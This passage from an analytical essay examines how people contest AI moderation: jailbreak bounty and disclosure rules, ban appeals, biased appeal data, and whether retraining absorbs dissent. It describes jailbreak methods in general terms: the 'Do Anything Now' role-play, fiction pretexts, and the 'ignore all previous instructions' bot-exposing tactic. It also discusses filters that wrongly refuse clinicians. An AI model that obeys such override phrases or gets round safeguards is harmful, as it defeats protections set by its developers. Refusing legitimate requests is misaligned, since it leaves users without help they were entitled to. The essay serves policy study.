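Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024), in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, ask whose values determine what testers look for. They argue that companies rarely explain how they define harm, and that engineers can end up relying on their own sense of what is harmful. Early social media companies relied on their employees' judgement too, and often underestimated harms to women and minorities. OpenAI consulted more than 50 outside experts before releasing GPT-4 in 2023, but they came mainly from cybersecurity and from trust and safety, the field that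 handles abuse on online platforms.

The essay also considers the testers, who include employees, volunteers and low-paid contractors, often overseas. Employees have more job security but may be unable to refuse an assignment or speak publicly about what they find. Testers may have to imagine themselves as abusers or terrorists and then read what the model writes in response. Gillespie and colleagues work at Microsoft and base the essay on their earlier research, without new data. They say it is unclear how many of the problems red teams find ever get fixed.

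The question about values also applies to wrongful refusals. At DEF CON, most reports were about getting past safeguards, and few participants looked for harmless behaviour that contradicted the model card. A company that rewards testers for making a model say something dangerous gives them little reason to check whether the model refuses legitimate requests, such as a nurse's.

### What reporters may tell other people

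A reporter who disagrees with a company's decision may be able to ask another expert or publish the finding, depending on the programme.

| Programme | Who can report? | Does it pay? | When may the reporter publish? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, weapons-related jailbreaks | Accepted applicants who sign a non-disclosure agreement | Yes | Only with Anthropic's consent, even after a fix |
| OpenAI, weapons-related jailbreaks | Accepted applicants who sign a non-disclosure agreement | Yes | Only with OpenAI's consent |
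| Anthropic, cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5 | Anyone | No | After agreeing the timing with Anthropic |
| Anthropic, flaws in code and infrastructure | Researchers who follow its rules | Yes | After written confirmation from Anthropic |

The weapons programmes cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a new universal jailbreak in 2024, and a later round offered up to $25,000, according to Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that under the current terms, accepted researchers submit their findings without seeing the company's grading criteria.

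Companies have a good reason to want a flaw kept secret until it is fixed. Anthropic says in its security policy that coordinating the timing of publication prevents harm to its services, its customers and others. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this, but object to secrecy agreements that continue indefinitely. Katie Moussouris, the security expert who read the Amazon report, asks why anyone would sign one just to tell an organisation what is wrong with it.

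Some details may be worth keeping secret even after a fix. Piet and colleagues found that most new jailbreaks resemble old ones, so an attacker could adapt a published prompt. But that risk doesn't justify hiding that someone found a serious jailbreak, how the company rated it or how long the fix took. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a reasonable compromise in which researchers would keep full prompts and harmful answers confidential but could describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period. The researchers could also tell governments and other affected companies.

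Companies may also stay silent because they fear lawsuits. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars' warning that a written record of a risk could later help prove that a company was negligent. They suggest this may discourage companies from acknowledging reports, though they do not show that any company ignored one for this reason.

Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) shortens the period before Anthropic discloses a flaw from 90 days to 30 for serious cases and 45 for the rest. According to Bureau of AI's *Anthropic's 30-Day AI Vulnerability Disclosure Guide*, these deadlines take effect in January 2027 and cover flaws that Anthropic reports to other organisations, not flaws that outsiders report to Anthropic. Under the policy for outsiders' reports, researchers must wait for Anthropic's written confirmation before they publish a security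 flaw, and must also follow HackerOne's disclosure guidelines. The policy does not itself set a date by which Anthropic must reply.

### Outside judges and legal protection

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent expert to hear appeals from people who think a company has underrated the flaw they reported. Senior managers would have to approve any decision to overrule the original grade, and the company would publish how often this happened. In the longer term, they propose an independent organisation to receive jailbreak reports, grade them, notify every affected company and coordinate publication. Their model is the CERT Coordination Center, which has done similar work for software flaws since 1988.

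*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, instead proposes giving the US government the central role. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency would reproduce each reported jailbreak and test it on other companies' models. They would then judge how widely it works, whether it keeps working in long conversations and autonomous tasks, how dangerous its results are, and how many people could use it. The response could range from a simple fix to cutting off public access.

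Government judges would have less reason than a developer to protect the model's reputation, and tests on several models could have quickly settled part of the Fable 5 dispute. But a security agency may care more about attacks than about harmless users losing access, and neither proposal gives those users a way to object to the fix.

Longpre and colleagues have built something more modest, an open-source reporting tool called FLARE-AI, after consulting 49 experts from 32 organisations. Reporters first say whether the flaw has already caused harm and whether someone could misuse it, and the rest of the form adjusts to their answers. Only six fields are compulsory. Reporters can download the report without giving a name, or send it to several developers, security agencies and public databases at once, but each recipient still decides what to do with it. The form accepts any kind of flaw, so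 people could in principle use it to report wrongful blocks. The team has tested early versions with security researchers but has not yet measured whether the tool leads to more reports or faster fixes.

Researchers also need assurance that they won't get into trouble for reporting a flaw, since testing a model for harmful answers can break the company's terms. A safe harbour is a promise not to take legal action against people who test a system in good faith and follow certain rules. Anthropic makes this promise in its security policy, but reserves the right to decide who has acted in good faith and does not mention protection from an account ban. The policy also excludes jailbreaks from the bounty, so Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that it may not clearly protect people who report them.

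McGregor and colleagues want safe harbour for independent testing even where a company has no formal reporting programme. Longpre and colleagues also call such protection essential. A criminal could abuse it by claiming to be a researcher after getting caught. Anthropic's rules for security testing already address much of this risk by requiring researchers to report what they find, go no further than they need to prove the flaw, and keep no data. Similar rules for jailbreaks could protect someone who promptly reports a dangerous answer without protecting someone who uses it.

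## How appeals against bans and removals feed moderation systems

An appeal against a ban or a removal is the closest thing to contestation that ordinary users have, because the company has to rule on the user's own case. The decision can also become training data. When a reviewer restores a post, engineers gain an example of a harmless post that their system mistook for a harmful one.

### From notice to outcome

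Suppose the company bans the nurse's account after a week of questions about ricin. Under Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, being blocked does not by itself indicate a violation, so one blocked question shouldn't put her account at risk. But the policy forbids deliberately bypassing safeguards without permission, so her case would be weaker if she had got her answer by pretending to write a crime novel.

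Software may have made the final decision to ban her. In a European transparency report covering 2024, OpenAI described an automated system that tracks each account's violations, sends warnings, and can close the account after repeated misuse. Staff had typically reviewed each violation, but the system could then act on the total by itself.

To submit an appeal to Anthropic, she must log in with the banned account to reach the form. OpenAI takes appeals by email or through its support staff. If the notice gave no reason, she must guess what to argue. Anthropic bans people for repeatedly violating its usage policy, creating an account in an unsupported location or breaking its terms of service. Proof that she is a nurse might answer a charge of violating the usage policy, but it wouldn't help if she was banned for her location.

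A person or a program then reviews the appeal. In its report on 2024, OpenAI stated that a human agent reviewed appeals against account terminations. On its current moderation page, dated May 2026, OpenAI says only that it "may reassess" the decision in light of any new information. It also warns that it may act against people who misuse the complaints process, for instance by submitting manifestly unfounded notices. Some such rule is necessary because spammers can automate appeals, but it gives nervous users a reason not to appeal.

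### What the company can learn from an outcome

If the reviewer reverses the ban, the nurse gets her account back. The company can also use the reversal in at least three ways to change how its system treats other people.

When an appeal succeeds, the platform can label the disputed messages "harmless" before it next retrains its classifier. It can also label messages "harmful" after rejecting an appeal. If the reviewer was wrong to reject the appeal, the training data now contain a mistake that a second check appears to have confirmed.

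The company can also use appeal results to adjust a classifier's removal threshold. In a hypothetical example, a classifier removes every post that scores 0.7 or more. Reviewers overturn 60 percent of the appealed removals that scored between 0.7 and 0.8, but only 5 percent of those above 0.9. Raising the threshold to 0.8 would prevent many of the mistakes, but the classifier would also miss more harmful posts.

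For images, the company may need to edit a bank, a stored collection of pictures that reviewers have already judged. Software converts each banked picture into a string of data called a hash and compares it with the hashes of other pictures. A match can trigger automatic removal, so one mistaken entry can take down every copy of a harmless picture. Deleting the entry protects people who haven't posted the picture yet.

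A successful appeal doesn't have to lead to any of these changes. The staff who restore accounts may work on a different team from the engineers who maintain the classifier, and unless someone tells the engineers the result, the system will make the same mistake again.

### Mistakes that nobody appeals

Even a company that learns from every successful appeal learns only about people who appealed. Suppose a platform removes 10,000 posts from each of two groups of users, and 2,000 of the removals in each group are mistakes. One group appeals half of the mistakes, and the other appeals 5 percent. If reviewers correct 80 percent of the appealed mistakes, the company can learn from 800 corrections in the first group and 80 in the second.

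| | Group that appeals often | Group that rarely appeals |
|---|---|---|
| Posts removed | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Wrong removals | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Wrong removals appealed | 1,000 | 100 |
| Mistakes the company finds | 800 | 80 |
| Mistakes left on record as correct removals | 1,200 | 1,920 |

The true error rate is 20 percent for both groups, but in the company's records it is 8 percent for the group that appeals often and 0.8 percent for the other. A manager with a limited budget would naturally send engineers to help the first group.

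Retraining can then turn this difference on paper into a real one. Suppose each group uses its own harmless slang phrase that the classifier mistakes for a threat, and these phrases account for all the wrong removals. For the group that appeals often, 1,200 of the 2,000 posts with its phrase are still labeled "harmful" in the new training data, so the classifier learns to score the phrase at about 0.60. For the other group, 1,920 of 2,000 posts still have that label, so its phrase scores about 0.96. If the threshold for removal is 0.7, posts with the first group's phrase now stay up, while posts with the other group's phrase are still removed.

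The company learns the right answer only for some cases, and those cases are not a random sample. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. Courts face a version of it when they study bail decisions, because they can observe whether a released defendant commits another crime but not what a jailed defendant would have done.

Checking a random sample of decisions largely solves the problem. If experienced reviewers examined 500 random removals from each group, they would expect to find about 100 mistakes in each, regardless of who had appealed. OpenAI said in its report on 2024 that human raters periodically check its systems' outputs to find areas where classifiers perform badly. Such checks cost money, and the raters have to understand the slang, because reviewers who misread it the same way the classifier does will approve its mistakes.

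Companies publish very little about who appeals. Anthropic's half-yearly totals work out at roughly three to five appeals per 100 bans, with no breakdown by country, language or occupation. The rate is probably low partly because many banned accounts belong to spammers who expected to lose them. But the totals don't show how many belonged to people who never saw the notice, couldn't write in the reviewer's language or assumed nobody would read the appeal.

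Penalties for bad appeals may also affect who appeals. Maynard, in *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, analysed the reports that very large platforms filed under European law for the second half of 2025. YouTube alone reported about 1.5 million suspensions for "manifestly unfounded complaints". Many of these complaints may have been baseless, but a user with a good case who didn't understand the procedure well could easily decide that appealing was too risky.

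### The Colombian police cartoon

In 2022, Meta upheld more than 200 appeals over the same picture but left the picture in its image bank. The Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its moderation decisions, investigated after one user's appeal failed and described the case in *Colombian police cartoon* (2022).

In September 2020, during protests over a police killing, a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon version of the national police crest. It showed three officers beating a person on the ground, with a caption that Meta translated as "Baton and Kick". The cartoon broke no rule, but a human reviewer mistakenly added it to an image bank meant for criminal organisations, despite a safeguard that required two reviewers to agree. In January 2022, after three people had seen the cartoon, Meta's software matched it to the bank and removed it.

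When the user appealed, Meta kept the post down but changed the reason from its policy on dangerous organisations to its policy on violence and incitement. Both reasons were wrong. A user who refuted the first by showing that the cartoon didn't support a criminal group would still have lost the appeal.

Other people who had posted the same picture appealed 215 of the removals, and reviewers decided 210 of those appeals in their favour. Meta had a monitoring system for this situation, and the successful appeals triggered an alert to its engineers. But the cartoon was still in the bank a month later, when the Oversight Board raised the case. The Board couldn't establish whether the engineers had told the team responsible for reviewing the cartoon.

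The 210 successful users got their posts back, but the bank could still remove other users' posts of the cartoon. The user who brought the case to the Board had presumably lost one of the other five appeals. After the Board selected the case, Meta restored the remaining posts and cancelled the penalties attached to them. Meta would not let the Board publish the total number of removals, so outsiders can't tell how many people never appealed.

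The Board asked Meta to reassess banked pictures that attract many successful appeals, to limit how long a reassessment takes, and to publish error rates. By June 2023, according to Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*, some of its teams had an "appeals circuit breaker", and it expected more teams to adopt one. When a small number of appeals succeed and they make up a reasonable share of the total, the breaker pauses enforcement against a group of matching pictures until someone reviews them again. Staff can also move a harmless picture to an "ignore" bank, which protects it from future removal. For some established banks, teams identify entries with high appeal rates within 48 hours.

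Meta did not accept one deadline for all its banks, because they serve different policies. It also declined to publish their error rates, arguing that the figures would mislead people because later stages of moderation may correct earlier mistakes. That argument supports publishing figures for the later stages as well, but it is a weak reason to publish none, especially after a case in which engineers received an alert and the mistake remained.

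A circuit breaker is an improvement because it connects individual remedies to the rule, but it still relies on people appealing. If the invented platform set its breaker to trip after 100 successful appeals, the group with 800 would trip it easily, but not the group with 80.

### Wrongful bans in 2026

In March 2026, Meta announced that it would let AI judge more accounts and handle more appeals. It later laid off thousands of staff, including people who had done that work. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026), relaying a New York Times investigation, describes the case of Camille Hanson, who taught English through Facebook and Instagram accounts with nearly a million followers. Meta flagged the accounts for deletion that March, citing fraud and deception. A week after she appealed, Meta rejected the appeal and told her, "You cannot request another review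 of this decision."

Hackers took over the accounts of Athenia Rodney, who runs the group JuneteenthNY, and she then lost them over alleged child exploitation material. She sent identity documents, complained to a federal regulator and wrote to Meta employees on LinkedIn, but nothing worked until a newspaper intervened. In such a case, a reviewer who looks only at the posts may correctly find a violation and still punish the wrong person. The useful evidence is in the login records, which the company holds.

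Meta spokesman Daniel Roberts replied that the company's new AI tools make 13 percent fewer mistakes than human staff and catch 10 percent more violations, and that older tools had banned all five accounts the newspaper asked about. AI may well be more accurate than the people it replaced, but much depends on how Meta counts mistakes. If it counts successful appeals, and AI also decides the appeals, a flaw shared by both systems would lower the count without reducing the actual number of mistakes.

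SmarterArticles' *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (2026) describes a later case, drawing on reports by the Canadian Press and CBC. Jasmine Ault, a marketing consultant in Toronto, lost her Facebook and Instagram accounts in September. Within minutes of appealing, she learned that her case was closed and she couldn't appeal again. Meta told her only that her Facebook account "doesn't follow our rules". She paid US$14.99 for a subscription she believed included human support, but reached another chatbot, which closed her ticket. Ault suspects that someone tried to hack her account. Nobody outside Meta knows whether the ban was a mistake, and Ault couldn't show that it was without knowing which rule she was accused of breaking.

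ChatGPT users made similar complaints in November. VPNLab.io's *ChatGPT deactivates accounts without warning, even Pro* (2026) collects their posts, which nobody has independently checked. One subscriber reported that a first appeal failed within minutes and a second, more detailed one in about a minute. Another said they had only one account, but OpenAI linked it to a previously banned one and rejected their appeal about an hour later. One of the banned subscribers belonged to OpenAI's access programme for cybersecurity specialists and logged in with a physical security key, so passing the company's checks apparently didn't protect them. As of November 8, OpenAI had not explained the bans or said how many accounts they affected.

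A rejection after one minute almost certainly means that no person read the appeal. The decision could still be right, since software can read a long message in seconds and many bans are correct. Whether the review could have changed the result is a better test than its speed. If a program only reruns the original check on the same data, it will reach the same answer however good the user's new evidence is.

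Some mass bans come from software faults. Washenko (2026), in *A bug in Discord's safety systems incorrectly banned accounts since May*, reports that a fault at the chat platform Discord may have caused around 8,200 mistaken bans by early July. When many bans share a cause, the platform can reverse them all after one investigation, including bans on people who never appealed. A reviewer who considers each appeal separately may reject them all, because each account's record looks bad and doesn't show the bug.

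OpenAI has had such a fault too. In *Account Deactivated*, a thread on its developer forum, rvarella asked why appeals were failing after a bug had reportedly closed accounts. A reply confirmed that a known issue, since resolved by the company, had wrongly deactivated some accounts. Users who still had no access had to open a support ticket. In another thread, *Account Deactivated by Glitched Fraud System Post-Incident*, a developer blamed a ban on a fault in OpenAI's coding tool and complained that an "AI-assisted support" message had rejected the appeal without explanation. The developer may have misjudged the cause. But when a company knows that its own bug closed accounts, it can search for them itself. If it relies on users to ask, it will miss those who have given up.

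### What appeal statistics can show

Anthropic's figures can be compared over two years using its reports of February 2025, August 2025, January 2026 and July 2026. The appeal figures for late 2025 also appear on No AI Lockout's *Public Data*, a campaign page about lost accounts.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Appeals per 100 bans | Bans overturned | Overturned per 100 appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
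| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 3.3 | 1,500 | 4.2 |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 5.1 | 1,000 | 2.9 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 3.6 | 1,700 | 3.3 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 3.5 | 42,000 | 10.6 |

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic banned almost eight times as many accounts as in the previous six months. Appeals grew at nearly the same rate, but reversals grew about 25-fold. These totals are consistent with at least three explanations. The company may have made more mistakes as it banned people faster, its reviewers may have got better at spotting mistakes, or it may have begun banning a different kind of account.

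A low overturn rate is just as hard to interpret. Let w be the share of appeals that come from wrongly banned people, and c the share of those people whom reviewers correctly restore. If reviewers never restore an account that deserved its ban, then

overturn rate = w × c

Two hypothetical companies each receive 1,000 appeals. At the first, 40 come from wrongly banned people, and careful reviewers restore 36 of their accounts. At the second, 360 come from wrongly banned people, and hasty reviewers also restore 36. Both companies report an overturn rate of 3.6 percent, but the first rejected 4 wrongly banned people and the second rejected 324.

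A company could find out which of the two it resembles by having experienced staff review a sample of rejected appeals without seeing the earlier result. If they would have restored almost none, the low rate reflects accurate bans. Reviewing a sample of bans that nobody appealed would reveal mistakes that the appeal figures leave out. Anthropic's totals include neither check.

OpenAI reveals less. Its *Trust & transparency* page gives totals for government data requests and child safety reports, but none for bans or appeals worldwide. The company publishes its European moderation data in separate files. The *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* states that OpenAI counts warnings to users as suspensions of service. Dividing complaints by suspensions would therefore make appeals look rarer than they are.

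Overturn rates are much higher on the big online platforms. Maynard calculates that the platforms that disclosed outcomes fully or partly reversed their decisions in 39.1 percent of 45.3 million complaints in the second half of 2025. The rate was 46.2 percent at TikTok, 9.6 percent at YouTube and 93.5 percent at the online shop SHEIN. These rates aren't directly comparable with Anthropic's, because the complaints mostly concern posts and product listings rather than chatbot accounts. The platforms are also hard to compare with each other, since YouTube's low rate could reflect accurate removals, strict reviewers or the many unfounded complaints it reports. Outside dispute bodies could help distinguish between these explanations, but platforms don't supply the content needed for a review in most suspension cases, according to Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026).

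The choice of denominator can change a reported error rate even more. SmarterArticles quotes Meta's global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, who wrote in January 2025 that one or two of every ten removals may have been mistakes. Meta has since reported that it wrongly removes less than 0.1 percent of all content on Facebook and Instagram. The second figure is more than a hundred times smaller, but it is a share of all content, while someone deciding whether to appeal needs the share of removals that were mistakes. If users post a million items and Meta removes 5,000, of which 750 are harmless, 15 percent of its removals are mistakes, and it has wrongly removed 0.075 percent of all content.

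### Telling anger from abuse

People who think an AI system has treated them unfairly often get angry with it. On October 8, 2026, Anthropic announced a rule, effective November 12, against "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior toward our models". The company has said it is highly uncertain whether Claude has moral status, meaning whether its treatment matters for its own sake. Such a rule could protect a model from cruelty, if cruelty can harm it, but a careless version would also punish people for complaining rudely.

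CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model* (2026) reports that Anthropic means its rule against abusing Claude for extreme cases, in which users are repeatedly cruel "with no discernible purpose". The rule exempts ordinary frustration, pushback, dark themes in fiction, and the testing of models. It shouldn't apply to a nurse who swears at Claude three times over a blocked question, because she has an obvious purpose and soon stops.

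Protest is harder to tell from cruelty when the user persists. Suppose a user insults Claude for an hour because it keeps refusing the same request. The purpose was clear in the first ten minutes, but by the end a reader might see only insults. Zheng and colleagues found that protest gets less out of a model than explanation does, so an angry user who never thinks of explaining may keep protesting without success and look increasingly like someone being cruel for fun. Kimmins (2026) notes in *AI Giant Bans Users Who Bully Its Chatbot* that it is unclear how Anthropic will distinguish protest from cruelty.

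The main penalty for breaking the new rule is mild. Claude can end the abusive conversation, as it has been able to do since August 2025. Sood (2026), in *Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude*, points out that the rule doesn't explicitly mention banning users. But it is part of the general usage policy, which allows Anthropic to warn, limit, suspend or ban anyone it suspects of a violation.

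Anyone reviewing such a ban would need the whole conversation to see what provoked the insults. Anthropic needs to take similar care if it uses ended conversations as training examples of abuse. People have less reason to complain about losing a single conversation than about losing an account, so the company would probably hear about very few of the mistaken endings. If it counted every unchallenged ending as correct, Claude could learn to cut off angry people who had a legitimate complaint.

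## The argument that retraining absorbs dissent, and the replies

If Claude learned from angry users' conversations to cut off other angry users sooner, those users would have made things worse for people like themselves. The charge of absorption is that something like this happens routinely, even when everyone at the company means well. It runs in five steps:

1. The company converts people's challenges into training data.
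2. The conversion drops their reasons and keeps only a verdict on the output, such as a thumbs-down or the label "harmful".
3. The company alone decides what the data mean.
4. Retraining on the data makes the system harder to challenge.
5. People who object to the system therefore strengthen the thing they object to.

On their own, the first three steps would show only that a company can use a challenge without answering it. The fourth leads to the harsher conclusion that challengers might have done better to keep quiet.

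### Co-optation and the ladder of participation

The worry predates AI. In *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), the sociologist Philip Selznick studied the Tennessee Valley Authority, a US federal agency that built dams and supplied electricity. He defined co-optation as bringing new elements into an organisation's leadership or policy-making structure to avert threats to its stability or existence. Formal co-optation gives outsiders a visible share of the responsibility but no real power, while informal co-optation gives real power to outsiders strong enough to threaten the organisation. *Power Relations across Organizations and Fields* (2021) credits the book with inspiring research on organisations as sites of political struggle between interest groups.

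A thumbs-down fits neither form, because the company takes the information without bringing in the person who gave it. Verified-access programmes come closer. Security professionals complained about Fable 5's filter, but those who pass Anthropic's checks have less reason to press for a better one for everyone else. Albert Hirschman similarly worried that the customers best able to complain are often the first to leave. The programme could quieten critics, though nothing suggests that Anthropic set it up for that purpose.

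Later writers applied the term "co-optation" to ideas as well as people. *How organizational research can avoid the pitfalls of a co-optation perspective* cites a definition in which opponents "adopt aspects of the content of a movement's discourse, while subverting its intent". Suppose a nurse reports that her question about ricin was blocked and argues that clinicians should be allowed to ask about poisons. If the company uses her question to train its filter to recognise toxicology more reliably, it has used the content of her complaint against her intent.

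Co-optation can also be partial. Community mediation began in the United States in the late 1970s as an alternative to courts that its supporters found slow, expensive and unresponsive. According to *A Stage Model of Social Movement Co-optation* (2005), the movement became more institutionalised over the next quarter-century and was co-opted to varying degrees through its relationship with the courts.

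Arnstein's *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969) judged official schemes for involving poor Americans in urban programmes by how much power they gave people. It defined citizen participation as "a categorical term for citizen power", meaning a redistribution of power to people whom politics and the economy had excluded. The bottom two of the ladder's eight rungs, manipulation and therapy, do not count as participation. The next three, informing, consultation and placation, are tokenism. Only the top three, partnership, delegated power and citizen control, give people real power.

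In Arnstein's example of therapy, a father in Pennsylvania took his seriously ill baby to a hospital, where a young doctor told him to go home and feed the baby sugar water. The baby died that afternoon of pneumonia and dehydration. When the father complained to the board of a local anti-poverty agency, it invited him to childcare classes and promised that someone would telephone the hospital director. The board treated the complaint as a sign that the father needed help, and did not investigate the hospital.

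On Arnstein's ladder, a feedback button counts as consultation at best, since the company asks for opinions without promising to act on them. The outside experts who commented on Anthropic's biology rules were nearer to placation, in which people may advise but those in power still decide. But Arnstein was writing about public programmes, which residents had a democratic claim to control. Customers have a weaker claim to run a company's spam filter, so a company does nothing wrong just by staying low on the ladder, though it is harder to defend if it claims to be higher.

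Critics call this participation-washing. *Power to the People?* (Birhane, Isaac and colleagues, 2022) uses the term for efforts that are mislabelled as participation, weakly carried out, or used to co-opt participants' voices for aims already decided. Several of the researchers worked at Google or DeepMind, so the criticism comes partly from inside the industry. The paper adds that participating "requires knowing that one is participating". By that standard, a company shouldn't count people as having had a say if their chats train a model because they never noticed a setting.

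### Jailbreaking as protest

The argument that retraining absorbs dissent seems to fit jailbreakers best, because companies retrain models specifically to stop them. *Power at the Prompt* (2025), a master's dissertation from the University of Warwick, examines about 500 jailbreak prompts and policy documents. It treats jailbreaks as what the philosopher Michel Foucault called counter-conduct, resistance that arises inside a system of rules and exploits them. "Do Anything Now", an early ChatGPT jailbreak, exploited the model's training to follow instructions by telling it to play a character who ignored the rules.

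But a prompt seldom reveals why someone wrote it. The dissertation also discusses a string of nonsense characters that gets past safeguards by exploiting statistical weaknesses in the model, and a protester could paste in the same string as someone trying to poison the training data.

*Ignore All Previous Instructions* (Day, Jezierska and Woodgate, 2026) makes a better case for treating one kind of jailbreak as civic action. In its example, a social media user who suspects that an account posting Russian propaganda is a bot publicly tells it to ignore its previous instructions and write a cupcake recipe. If the account posts a recipe, everyone reading the thread has reason to think it is automated. Day and colleagues call this a nonviolent way to calm conflict, because it breaks the illusion that many real people hold the same hostile view, and nobody has to suppress a post.

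Day and colleagues argue for the tactic but don't test it, and they leave how well it works to later research. Their example is a widely shared screenshot that they describe as unverified. They think a mistaken accusation does little harm, since a real person will probably just be confused. But a real person might also post a recipe as a joke, and readers would then take them for a bot. They accept that the tactic can't replace action by platforms and governments, and that a bot that resists it may seem human.

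That last problem could arise without anyone wanting to protect propaganda. AI companies have good reason to train models to ignore commands from strangers, so that an attacker can't hijack an assistant that reads someone's email. The same training would make bots harder to expose. The fourth step of the charge looks plausible here, although the company was trying to stop attackers, not the people who lose their means of protest.

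The cupcake trick is easy to recognise as protest because the user acts in public, wants to expose whoever runs the bot, and has no use for the recipe. Most jailbreaks are harder to classify. One test is whether the person would still try if another chatbot gave the same answer freely. Someone who only wanted the answer would switch, but someone who objected to the rule would still have a reason to try.

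Suppose a nurse gets an answer from a chatbot by pretending to be writing a crime novel, then goes back to work. A toxicologist uses the same pretence and publishes the conversation in an article. She argues that the rule she got around stops honest doctors but lets liars through, and asks the company to change it. Only the toxicologist is protesting, yet the company's logs could contain exactly the same words in both cases. A company that trains only on its logs would miss her objection, because it is in the article.

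A sincere objection doesn't entitle anyone to a dangerous answer. The toxicologist can make her point with advice on treating a patient, without extracting a recipe for poison. If the company closes the loophole she found, it still hasn't answered her argument.

### Helping people who never complain

The best reply to the charge comes from research on social media. *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* (Douek, 2022) calls it misleading and incomplete to picture moderation as a kind of court, where moderators apply a platform's rules to one post after another. A blog summary of the article (Pluralistic, 2022) describes the same picture as a "decision factory" that makes billions of calls, with appeals for the ones it gets wrong. Douek argues that correcting individual errors is too weak a tool for such a large and changing system, and that lawmakers should pay more attention to decisions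 made "upstream of any individual case". For an AI filter, those would include what the rules forbid, where to set the threshold and which examples to train on.

In a hypothetical example, a filter wrongly blocks 100,000 questions a month, each from a different person, and 2 percent of those people complain. If staff review all 2,000 complaints and fix 80 percent of them, they help 1,600 people. If engineers instead use the complaints to retrain the filter and cut wrongful blocks by 60 percent, 60,000 more harmless questions get through every month, about 58,800 of them from people who would never have complained.

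A company that spent its whole budget on individual replies would mostly serve people with the time and confidence to write. It might also fail to fix the cause of the complaints, as Meta did when it upheld 210 appeals over the Colombian police cartoon but kept the picture in its image bank.

An engineer could go further and argue that being responsive means learning from complaints. Most people who report a wrongly blocked question want the chatbot to answer questions like it. A company that fixes the filter without replying to them has arguably responded better than one that sends a thoughtful letter and changes nothing. If a nurse's blocked question was about a patient who went home weeks ago, a better answer for the next patient may be the only useful remedy.

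This reply addresses errors well, but people also want a response for other reasons. Verfassungsblog (2024) takes a list of reasons for keeping a human in an automated process, drawn up by the legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and W. Nicholson Price, and applies it to content moderation. The list includes correcting errors, justifying decisions by giving reasons, protecting the dignity of the person affected, and making it clearer who is accountable. Retraining may reduce errors without doing any of the others.

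Douek's argument doesn't support leaving companies to retrain in private, either. According to a review in the online law journal Jotwell, Douek's lesson is to borrow from administrative law, which governs how public agencies make and carry out policy, instead of from the courts. The European Union has moved in this direction by requiring the largest platforms to assess systemic risks, which is the subject of *Making Systemic Risk Assessments Work* (Eder, 2024). A company that retrains its own filter and publishes its own improvement figure is following the engineering part of the systems view without the outside check.

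### How well the five steps hold up

Companies convert many challenges into training data, but they also discard many. The AI filter tested by Don-Yehiya and colleagues kept less than half of the negative feedback it received. A discarded complaint can't strengthen the model, but the company has still ignored the person who sent it, which is a different wrong from absorbing the complaint and needs its own remedy. Staff also sometimes read complaints and act on them directly, as OpenAI did when it withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o.

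The second step, that converting complaints into training data drops the reasons behind them, is true of ratings and labels. Arnstein's account of Denver shows what is lost. City planners assumed that poor residents who shopped at expensive local stores needed lessons in consumer education. The residents explained that the shopkeepers also gave credit, offered advice and cashed welfare cheques. The planners and residents then agreed to create neighbourhood credit institutions instead. If the residents could only have given the lessons a thumbs-down, the planners might have tried to improve the lessons without learning why people used those stores.

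The second step is too sweeping, because reasons can survive if engineers write them into a filter's constitution. But a complainant can't tell whether her reasons did.

The third step is nearly right. Outside experts and governments sometimes influence how a company interprets a challenge, but ordinary users seldom do. Users often have little influence in AI projects that call themselves participatory, too. *Reconfiguring Participatory Design to Resist AI Realism* (Gautam, 2024) cites a review of 80 such projects, of which only three involved the people concerned throughout the design and ten involved them in deciding what the AI was for.

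Whoever designs the question also limits the answers. Surveys in the 1960s found that poor mothers most wanted small playgrounds. Arnstein explains that most of them didn't know what else they could ask for, and might have ranked playgrounds lower if they had known free health insurance was possible. Similarly, people who choose between two polite refusals can't tell the company they wanted an answer.

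Communities that control their own data can bargain over its use. In 2018, Māori speakers in New Zealand recorded and annotated 300 hours of their language in ten days. Birhane and colleagues recount that the speakers then kept the recordings from companies and insisted that any technology built with them must primarily benefit Māori people. A chatbot user has no comparable leverage, because pressing the feedback button gives the company the conversation before anyone has agreed how the company will use it.

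The fourth step conflates two meanings of "harder to challenge". Retraining often makes a system harder to bypass, which is the purpose of training on jailbreaks, but it doesn't follow that the system becomes harder to criticise. For example, the cybersecurity classifier that followed the Amazon report blocked one technique almost completely but also gave programmers more to complain about.

Retraining can also weaken criticism by satisfying most of the critics. If a filter wrongly blocks 50,000 people, including parents asking about a rash, journalists will probably take an interest. After an update, it might block only 7,500, mostly toxicologists and other specialists. Their complaints are as good as before, but they have lost most of their allies. The update may also help them, because once the accidental blocks are gone, the company can no longer blame a clumsy filter and the argument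 is plainly about its policy.

So the conclusion follows only for some challengers, depending largely on what "the thing they object to" means. A parent who objected to a mistaken block and now gets an answer has strengthened the chatbot, but never opposed the chatbot itself.

### When a more accurate filter makes things worse

Retraining may be the remedy a user wants when the user and the company agree on a rule and the filter has misapplied it, but if they disagree about the rule itself, a filter that applies it more accurately can leave the user worse off.

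In a hypothetical example, a company wants to block all toxicology questions, while clinicians think it should allow those about treating poisoned patients. People send 1,000 such treatment questions and 10,000 harmless medical questions on other subjects. After the clinicians report their blocked questions, the company labels them "toxicology, block", adds examples from other fields labelled "allow", and retrains the filter.

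| | Old filter | Retrained filter |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked questions about treating poisoning | 700 of 1,000 | 950 of 1,000 |
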